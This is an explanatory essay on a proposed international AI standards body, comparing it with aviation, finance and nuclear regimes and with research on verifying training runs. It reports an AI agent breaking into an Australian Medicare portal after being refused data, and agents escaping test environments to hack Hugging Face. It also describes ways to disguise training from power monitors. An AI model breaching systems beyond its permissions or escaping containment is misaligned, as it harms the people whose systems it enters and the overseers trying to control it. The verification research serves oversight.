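# The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization: an international body to set and monitor AI standards

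## What the 2023 paper proposed and why

The Advanced AI Governance Organization (the Organization) is a proposed international body that would set standards for advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose AI systems. It would also help countries apply those standards and might check whether they comply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) described the Organization in July 2023. As of early December 2026, no such body with monitoring powers over the leading AI states exists.

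Three of the eleven authors, including Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind and another, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI, two companies whose models the standards would cover. The rest were academics, among them Robert Trager of Oxford and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio of Montréal. Besides the Organization, the paper outlined a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus, a Frontier AI Collaborative to widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project to do technical research.

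The paper joined a debate about international AI governance that had grown that spring. In April 2023 the AI experts Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI. Rumman Chowdhury, later one of the paper's eleven authors, made a similar appeal in *Wired*. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, followed in May, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also published a proposal. Most of these calls drew a comparison with an existing body, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Ho (2023) granted that such analogies are a useful start but warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. Ho wanted to ask first which risks and benefits need international management, then which functions those require,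 and only then which organization could perform them.

### Functions and objectives

A standard here means an agreed rule or procedure for developing, deploying or regulating AI, which is not binding unless a law or treaty makes it so. The standards Ho and colleagues have in mind include risk assessments before a company trains or releases a model, training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of the model, and monitoring after release. Implementation support is the money, training and technical help a country may need to put such standards into practice, for example to set up and run a regulator. Ho and colleagues are more guarded about compliance monitoring, saying that the Organization "may" do it, alone or with industry groups, for an international regime that states have not yet agreed on.

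One aim of the proposed organization is to spread safety rules across countries and make them consistent. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" expects standards to spread in three ways, none of which requires the power to punish anyone. First, a regulator with a ready-made standard does not have to work out which safety rules an advanced model needs, which presumably matters most where specialists are scarce. Second, a government that ignores a widely accepted standard faces pressure to explain why. Third, a shared standard makes later negotiations easier because the parties already have common terms.

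Matching rules also have commercial appeal. Developers may hesitate to export powerful AI systems to countries whose regulation is unsuitable or inconsistent, and future laws may forbid such exports. A country that meets the international standard, with help if it needs it, would have a better chance of keeping access to these systems.

The other objective is to stop states from undercutting each other's regulatory commitments, and here the authors think that monitoring may be necessary. A table in the paper, in which the body appears under the name "Advanced AI Governance Agency", matches functions to aims. Monitoring gets a "No" for harmonizing regulation, a "Maybe" for safe development and use, and a "Yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Standard setting gets a "Yes" for harmonization and for safety, and a "No" for geopolitical risk. (Nothing in the text turns on the change of name.)

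Game theory suggests a reason for this pattern, although Ho and colleagues do not put it in those terms. Countries that merely want their rules to match have a coordination problem. Once a standard exists, each gains by following it as long as the others do, so they don't need inspectors. Countries in a race are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather see everyone regulate strictly than no one, but each does best if its rivals regulate strictly while it does not. Publishing a standard does not reduce that temptation, but monitoring can if states that catch a rival cheating can respond, for instance by closing their markets or withholding computing resources.

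The possible forms of monitoring differ mainly in who has to give outsiders access. In the least intrusive form, states or developers report on themselves, as governments do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. For AI, this could include a register of training runs. A more intrusive approach is to audit national regulators. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, which works against money laundering), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization all examine whether a country has adopted good rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option is to detect and inspect large data centers. This would partly resemble IAEA safeguards, the system of declarations, measurements and inspections for nuclear material.

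The 2023 paper mentions data-center inspections, which "some observers" have asked about, but does not endorse them. It adds that consensus becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and concedes that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". This is a problem for the proposal, because rivalry between major powers is the strongest justification for monitoring. The paper raises two more hopeful possibilities, that the great powers may turn out to share an interest in safe systems, or that a regime could at least deal with competition on a smaller scale.

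### What the authors left open

Much of the Organization's structure is unspecified in the paper. It could be a new body or an existing one with a new mandate. It could be intergovernmental, or it could be multi-stakeholder, with companies and civil society groups taking part alongside governments.

Ho and colleagues think it may be important for governance to cover every country, especially the frontier states, whose companies develop the most capable systems. But they also expect that urgent risks may call for a smaller membership at first, made up of frontier states or of like-minded countries with relevant expertise. Smaller groups decide faster but then have more trouble enlisting the countries they left out. Ho and colleagues say they do not know which arrangement would be both legitimate and effective, and they do not claim that their grouping of functions into four institutions is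 the best available.

This modesty is reasonable in an early paper, but it leaves unclear whether China or OpenAI would have a seat. The proposed Organization could be a club of allies that shares safety rules or a universal body that inspects its members' data centers, and an argument for the club does not by itself justify the universal body.

### Rival designs

Other proposals were more definite. The Legal Priorities Project's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. It lists the proposed body under two of them, policy coordination and standards enforcement, which match the Organization's two objectives fairly well.

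Several similar proposals call for stronger enforcement. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. The Elders asked for a treaty-based safety agency modeled on the IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chowdhury, whose proposal the review classifies as coordination, went further than most. AI companies would fund her proposed organization without conditions, and it could order them to change a generative model or stop using it. Marcus and Reuel proposed an agency with a much more limited role, convening experts and developing governance and technical tools.

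The most similar proposal is the International AI Organization, which Trager later put forward with different co-authors. It relies on jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a country's regulation meets the standard instead of certifying each company or model. Certified countries would put up trade barriers against AI from uncertified ones, and against products whose supply chains contain it. These barriers are the main mechanism in Trager's later design, while Ho and colleagues mention import restrictions as only one incentive among several. Since national regulators would do the close inspection, industrial secrets would be less likely to leak than under an international inspectorate.

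The review also cautions against assuming that a new institution is the natural answer. It says that states increasingly prefer to extend existing norms or adapt existing bodies, and that people who draw analogies with organizations founded decades ago often underestimate how much has changed. It cites the researcher von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical ones. If that holds, the Organization's easiest work would be on technical standards, the least political part of its mandate.

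### Do harms cross borders in a way that national rules cannot handle?

The authors scatter their reasons for an international body over several pages. Put in order, the argument looks like this:

- Advanced AI can cause harm outside the country where a company develops it.
- Countries therefore cannot manage its risks adequately with national rules alone.
- Competition gives each country a reason to keep its own rules weak.
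- So countries need shared standards and, where the temptation to undercut is strong, some way of checking that others follow them.

An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the country or company that causes it. An AI developer's home government could prevent such a harm but bears only part of it, while the government whose citizens suffer it has every reason to act but no authority over the developer. Ho and colleagues pointed to systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals or help write malware, and to accidents that might follow once people use AI for higher-stakes work. Their conclusion, largely a forecast in 2023, was that national regulation may be ineffective against AI's risks "even within states".

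An incident in Australia now allows a partial test. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. It was researching medical spending and turned to the portal because another agency's site had refused it non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline that draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the Prime Minister's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. The Prime Minister disclosed the breach publicly on 23 September,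 the day the UN Security Council met to discuss frontier AI risk, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The case is good evidence for the claim that an affected country cannot protect itself by regulating at home. The access happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Nobody in Australia had bought or deployed the agent, so a rule about which AI products may enter the Australian market would not have applied. The government did not detect the intrusion either, and depended on a foreign company to check its own records and disclose what had happened.

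The breach is weaker evidence for a global threat. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. National law may also be able to do more. The inquiry that followed was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

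An American law requiring developers to warn foreign victims promptly would also have shortened the delay, as would an agreement between the two governments, and either would be simpler than a new organization. The likely reply in the paper's defense is that legislators in Washington are not accountable to Australians and have little reason to act quickly for them. That is a fair point about motive, but it supports only an international duty to notify, which is a small part of what the Organization would do. Even that duty would have to cover models still in training, because a duty that began at a product's release would have missed this case.

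### Could a large market do the job alone?

Undercutting can affect how strict national rules are, as well as how far they reach. States expect AI to bring geopolitical advantage, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that some people already opposed regulation for the sake of national competitiveness. They give economic competition as one reason a state might undercut another's commitments. If each government fears that strict rules will give a rival the lead, all of them may adopt weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

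An obvious objection is that a large enough market can set conditions for selling in it without waiting for other countries to agree. Foreign developers will meet those conditions wherever they are based, so a lax home government gives them little advantage. This is often called the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on companies abroad. *International AI Institutions* lists reliance on such unilateral regulation as an alternative to building new institutions.

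Since 2 August 2026 the EU has had the powers to try it. Its AI Act covers providers from outside the Union if they supply the European market. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models and evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate a model even before its release and restrict its access to the market, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to a Commission statement reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

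The Commission is already using these powers. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms, it sought answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December it was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU got this far without creating a new international body or getting US consent, which the Organization could not have done.

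Yet the same episode shows the limits of acting alone. The agents had escaped from test environments, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the law is weakest at the stage where the Medicare breach occurred. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, Gao notes. The unit meant to evaluate the models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

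Some governments also have more of this leverage than others. A developer would be reluctant to give up Europe's customers, but it might well give up a small country's customers rather than change how it trains its models, and the EU has little leverage over a developer with no European business. A unilateral rule also doesn't bind the government that wrote it, and countries that rely on the EU's rules have no say when the EU changes them. Xinhua reported that the EU has postponed its requirements for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. The delay leaves the EU's powers over general-purpose models intact, and competitive pressure was not necessarily the cause.

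The objection weakens the case for an international body but does not defeat it. The EU can already act against American developers, though with imperfect tools, while the Organization would first have to persuade the US government to join. A mediocre rule that applies to the leading companies may well do more good than an excellent one that does not cover them. Jurisdictional certification offers a way to combine the two approaches, because if countries closed their markets together, small states would gain some of the leverage that the EU now holds alone.

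Ho and colleagues had three worries about the Organization. Setting standards among many countries and interest groups tends to be slow, and AI may advance too fast for it. States may stay out because they disagree about the risks. If the agreement comes to resemble arms control, they may also stay out because they fear that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will take state secrets. Finally, it will be hard to decide which systems the Organization should govern, because billions of people already use AI and a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

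## Evidence from existing bodies: aviation, finance and nuclear energy

Governments have faced slow negotiations and reluctant members before, and have partly overcome them in other fields. Ho and colleagues named ICAO, FATF and the IAEA as the most similar existing bodies to the Organization. All three monitor governments, but none can punish a government by itself. Enforcement depends on airlines, banks and the UN Security Council, and the results have been very uneven.

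### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Technical panels draft its standards with help from industry, and a council of 36 states adopts them. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard may notify ICAO of the difference, so the rules vary more between countries than they appear to.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited national regulators, but not airlines. Its auditors, many on loan from governments, check whether a state has aviation laws, qualified inspectors, a licensing system and a way to fix the hazards it finds. The share of satisfactory answers is the state's "effective implementation" score. ICAO (2025) told its assembly that the average score was 67.71 percent at the end of 2024, and that 133 of the 187 audited states scored at least 60 percent. By the end of 2025 the average was 69 percent, according to ICAO's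 *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. States scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57 percent) and on ongoing surveillance (63 percent). Both tasks need skilled staff as well as laws, and an AI regulator would probably have the same trouble with them.

Scores rose by an average of 7.7 points across the audit areas between 2014 and 2024, but not every state improved. Among the states that ICAO audited from 2022 to 2024, 25 improved by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17. States can also postpone audits. In 2025 ICAO completed 20 monitoring activities and had seven postponements. It identified 2,862 shortcomings that year and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

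ICAO audited both China and the United States in 2024, and both countries lend it staff. This is the most encouraging fact about these audits for the Organization, because it shows that the two leading AI powers already let an international body assess their regulators in one safety-critical industry. In aviation, however, neither country fears that a visiting auditor will steal a decisive technology.

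It is harder to establish whether the audits make flying safer. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. With so few accidents each year, these figures are weak evidence either way. ICAO also found far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than it projected from earlier accident rates. But aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period, and ICAO credits several initiatives besides the audits.

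ICAO does not certify jurisdictions, although Ho and colleagues describe states as barring flights from those without "ICAO-certification". It publishes scores and flags serious concerns, but it cannot shut routes or restrict a country's airspace, according to *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, from the UN's information office for Western Europe (UNRIC). Governments impose the restrictions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends its own inspectors and puts each country in Category 1 or Category 2 (FAA, *IASA Results Definitions*). It tests countries against ICAO's standards, not American regulations (AviTrader, 2023). The European Commission keeps a separate list of airlines that may not fly in the EU.

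The American penalty is also milder than a ban. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica, the country's airlines could keep their existing US services but not add new ones. LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026) reports that Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023 and that the FAA assessed it again in August 2026.

In aviation, an international body writes the standards and inspects, and a few large markets decide the consequences of failing to meet them. An AI body on this model could work without enforcement powers, but it would need the United States and the European Union to set those consequences.

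### Finance

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a founding treaty. Its roughly forty members write 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, which more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries examine a state's laws and use 11 defined outcomes to judge whether they work in practice.

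FATF may put a country with serious gaps on its grey list, which means the country has promised to fix them by agreed dates and accepts closer monitoring (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The black list is for the worst cases, and FATF asks other countries to treat business with them as high-risk. In June 2026, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and kept Iran on the black list, subject to countermeasures (US Treasury, 2026). That left 22 jurisdictions on the grey list and three on the black list (Iran, Myanmar and North Korea) (Sanction Scanner, *FATF Plenary June 2026*, 2026). Algeria and Namibia left the grey list in June after completing their action plans (FATF, 2026), and FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco at a later meeting (FIN-FSA, *International cooperation*).

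FATF does not impose fines. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) studied what makes FATF's lists work in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. Morse recorded when countries criminalized terrorist financing in terms that met FATF's standard, then used a statistical model of the time to adoption to compare listed and unlisted countries. Listed countries changed their laws sooner. Morse attributes much of the effect to international banks, which treated a listing as a sign of risk and moved business elsewhere.

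This is the best evidence in any of the three fields that monitoring without formal sanctions can change national law. However, FATF does not list countries at random, and those it lists have weaker laws and so more left to change. Morse adjusts for differences between countries, but no such adjustment can account for all of them. The outcome measured is also the passage of laws, which may not reduce terrorist financing. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a broader FATF figure, that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This figure does not measure financial crime either, and the paper adds that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess.

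Applying the method to AI would require someone to fill the role of banks. Cloud providers and chip suppliers are the most likely candidates, since AI developers depend on them much as countries depend on foreign credit. But these companies would have to see a poor rating as a risk to themselves. Banks do because regulators penalize them for handling dirty money, whereas a chip company that sells to a badly regulated country faces no comparable penalty unless a government imposes one.

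### Nuclear energy

The IAEA comes closest to what people usually mean by international inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons agrees to declare its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, check the records, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody diverts the material to a bomb. The treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation, although they accept some inspections voluntarily.

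Iraq's nuclear program showed the weakness of relying on declarations. Through the 1980s, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and found the material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere, and the scale of the effort emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors could check whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little power to find out whether they were complete. A register of AI training runs would have the same weakness if nobody could look for runs that developers left out.

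The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, including research and equipment manufacturing, and inspectors gain access to more places at short notice and can take environmental samples. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran signed one but never ratified it. The agency also began to use material from national intelligence services. Trager and colleagues recount that, to protect the services' sources, it limited access to a few staff, who signed nondisclosure agreements. These reforms began only after a war and took years, but they show an inspectorate learning from failure.

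When a state breaks its agreement, the board can refer it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The board referred Iran in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked some of Iran's key nuclear sites. A year later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), based on an interim deal between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). By September 2026 Iran was calling routine inspections under continuing attack "materially impracticable", according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In October Grossi told the council that inspectors had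 had no access to key sites since the June 2025 attacks (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Even the strongest of the three inspectorates works only while the inspected state lets it in. The treaty is still useful because it gives Iran a legal duty to admit inspectors, which makes any refusal public and allows other governments to respond. Without that duty, they could not conclude anything in particular from Iran's silence.

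Critics rejected the nuclear comparison as soon as OpenAI's leaders and others began to make it. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that safeguards suit nuclear technology because inspectors can detect and measure nuclear material. Software has no comparable physical signature. Ho and colleagues point out that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are physical, costly and made by few companies. This partly answers Stewart and is the basis of the technical case for inspecting data centers. But it applies only to training, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it at almost no cost.

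Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis objected on different grounds in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, which Chatham House published the same year. They argued that the world had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do before it built institutions to control them, whereas claims that AI threatens human existence were still speculative. Incidents such as the Medicare breach have since made some cross-border harms concrete, though none on the scale of Hiroshima. A better answer is that the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and acquired its main inspection duties only after the treaty. A modest AI body could likewise come before any agreement on the gravest risks.

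A third difference weakens the analogy more than the other two. The five nuclear-weapon states all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, and the treaty let them keep their own. An AI inspectorate would be pointless if it exempted the leading countries, because the most dangerous systems would appear there. The Organization would therefore have to make inspection mandatory for the United States and China, which the IAEA never did for the great powers.

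### How far three examples can go

Ho and colleagues chose these three bodies as illustrations. All three still function, so a study of them alone misses schemes that collapsed or never began. Ho and colleagues do mention one failure, the attempt by members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree on a system of verification. The three examples show that some things are possible, such as great powers accepting audits and markets pushing smaller states to rewrite their laws, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a new body would be to achieve the same.

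Evidence from a wider range of treaties is less encouraging. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 224 studies, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Trager and colleagues cite this as a reason to tie AI rules to trade. That stretches the finding, because a safety agreement that threatens import bans is still not a trade treaty. But the review also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to improve treaties in other fields, which is more direct support for tying AI rules to trade.

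### Certification backed by trade

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose combines ICAO's audits with FATF's market pressure and makes both more formal. Mexico, which has already gone through the aviation version of this process, can serve as a hypothetical applicant.

Mexico would begin by passing a licensing law. In the authors' sketch, a developer would need a license for any model whose training takes more than about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a figure they expect regulators to revise as algorithms improve. The developer would have to describe its data, methods and hardware to the Mexican regulator beforehand, and the developer or a third party would assess the model's risks. Companies that train large models would need a separate license, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips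 would also need a license, and would have to account for those chips and turn away unlicensed customers.

The new organization would then examine whether Mexico's law matches the international standard and whether the government can enforce it. If Mexico had too few specialists, it could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, but Mexican authorities would still impose any penalties. If Mexico were certified, its products containing AI could enter other certified markets, and its companies would meet one of the conditions for buying advanced chips.

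In the stronger version of the plan, Mexico would also have to close its own market to AI from uncertified countries to keep its certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually has drawbacks for the government that does it, so each government prefers to leave it to the others. Under this rule, a government that declines to punish risks losing its own certificate, so enforcement becomes the default. ICAO has no equivalent rule, so the FAA is free to overlook a country's bad audit.

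The authors think that trade law would permit such barriers under its exceptions for safety and security, provided that governments do not use them as disguised protectionism. They also acknowledge that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement could shrink to its weaker form or collapse. Mexico is an easy case because its companies need American customers and chips far more than the United States needs Mexican AI. If the United States let its own standards slip, the other members would have to shut out the products their economies depend on most, which seems very unlikely. Certification therefore looks much more useful for bringing smaller countries up to a standard that the frontier states already accept than for getting the frontier states to accept one.

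### Models that anyone can download

Officials can refuse an aircraft permission to land, but a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) arrives as a file, and a company can build it into a product without its customers knowing. Trager and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

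On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that US companies, large and small, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, capable and easy to customize. The Record's November account of the report lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

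If the United States joined the certification scheme and China did not, a US import ban on Chinese models would first hurt American companies, which would have to find and replace models already inside their products. The Chinese developer would lose some paid business but could keep publishing weights for everyone else, and the ban could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. In aviation, a ban mainly hurts the foreign airline, which loses its routes, while most passengers can book another carrier.

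Import rules would still have some effect. A large company with auditors, insurers and government contracts has a lot to lose by hiding a forbidden model, and the chairs' proposal on federal contracts uses that leverage by regulating buyers rather than imports. The rules would be much harder to enforce against small firms, individuals, or a foreign manufacturer that used an uncertified model to design a product containing no AI. Restrictions on chip exports avoid most of these difficulties because chips are physical goods, so they are easier to enforce than the import rules. They can slow the training of new models in uncertified countries, but they cannot affect models already in circulation.

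The chairs' recommendations also depend on a model's country of origin, not on whether its developer met a safety standard. Under a certification scheme, Congress would have to admit a Chinese model that passed and exclude an allied country's model that failed. The FAA applies a test of that kind to airlines. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists China in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2.

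## Technical evidence: whether standards could keep pace and be checked

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already run a joint committee on AI standards, called SC 42. Standards bodies from 39 countries, including China and the United States, participate, and 25 others observe. The committee's record is a fair test of the worry that the proposed Organization would be too slow.

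### How long a standard takes

An ISO standard begins as a proposal, which the participating countries must approve. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it in response to the committee's comments. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the experts make technical changes after that, the text goes to a final eight-week vote. ISO estimates that the process usually takes about three years.

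SC 42 first met in April 2018 and published its standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022. In 2023 it published its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization should manage its AI systems. By comparison, Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Some standards stay useful for longer than this comparison suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess risks and assign responsibility for them, which still applies when a new model appears. The Organization would also need rules that go out of date much sooner, such as a list of dangerous capabilities to test for or a limit on computing power.

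Ho and colleagues anticipated the objection about speed. They suggested that the Organization could start with a small group of states, work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures. SC 42, for example, can already issue a technical specification with only the committee's approval, and in 2024 it published one on keeping AI systems controllable. Governments could also agree once on a duty to test models and let a small panel update the tests, much as ICAO's council updates aviation standards without a new treaty.

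This would shorten the voting but not the research, because a panel cannot standardize a test for a dangerous capability until someone has invented one that works. Still, slow procedure seems the easiest of the three objections to address, since governments choose the procedure themselves.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

Checking compliance is harder. The most detailed early plan came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. The aim is to catch a large training run that breaks an agreed rule, even when a government is trying to hide it. The scheme has five steps:

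1. Governments track every specialized AI chip from the factory to its owner and list it in a shared directory. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the inspectors can later retrieve a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that copy. The random timing stops the owner from swapping in harmless weights just beforehand.
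3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and saved intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner must produce a transcript that explains each one.
5. A computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs a few short segments of the transcript. If each segment leads to roughly the next saved version, the transcript is probably genuine, and the inspectors can check whether the run broke a rule.

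Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If a fraction *q* of all chips holds evidence of a training run, the chance that *s* random picks all miss it is (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>. When 1 percent of chips hold evidence, 230 picks give a 90 percent chance of finding some. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere among ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

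These numbers assume that the rest of the scheme works, and Shavit acknowledged that parts of it did not yet. Researchers had already forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of the re-running test, and no provably secure version existed. The chips' software could not reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would need an exemption. Companies had also already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Two years later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

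### What later studies have tested

Re-running has made the most progress. Shavit's inspectors could expect only an approximate match, because chips round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can replay any step in training its 1.6-billion-parameter model on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result, but training was about five times slower than with standard software. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combined quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional replays on models of up to 2 billion parameters, adding little overhead for the developer.

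Both methods have worked on real training runs, but for models far smaller than frontier models. Neither can rule out that the developer also trained a second model on other chips. A mathematical proof covering the whole run would remove the need for replays, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive" for large language models.

To find undeclared training, inspectors could measure the electricity that chips use. A meter outside the chip does not depend on software the operator controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) pointed out that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Several groups ran such tests within months.

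Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Training stands out because the chip repeatedly updates the model's weights, and each update causes a brief dip in power. The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen only the other three. Three of the disguises were caught at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which scatters small updates among ordinary inference, was caught only 48 to 88 percent of the time until the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip in power.

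Because inspectors cannot anticipate every disguise, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learned what permitted work looks like on one chip and flagged everything else. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the operator could sabotage it by secretly training during the reference recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely, and running a known training job as a check did not expose the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recording closely.

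Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a single meter for the whole facility to detect training, because a probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data center. Chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use has a rhythm. The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation.

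Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing was done, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the strictest extra conditions, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 percent. So a power meter may show that someone is training a model without showing whether the run has passed a legal limit.

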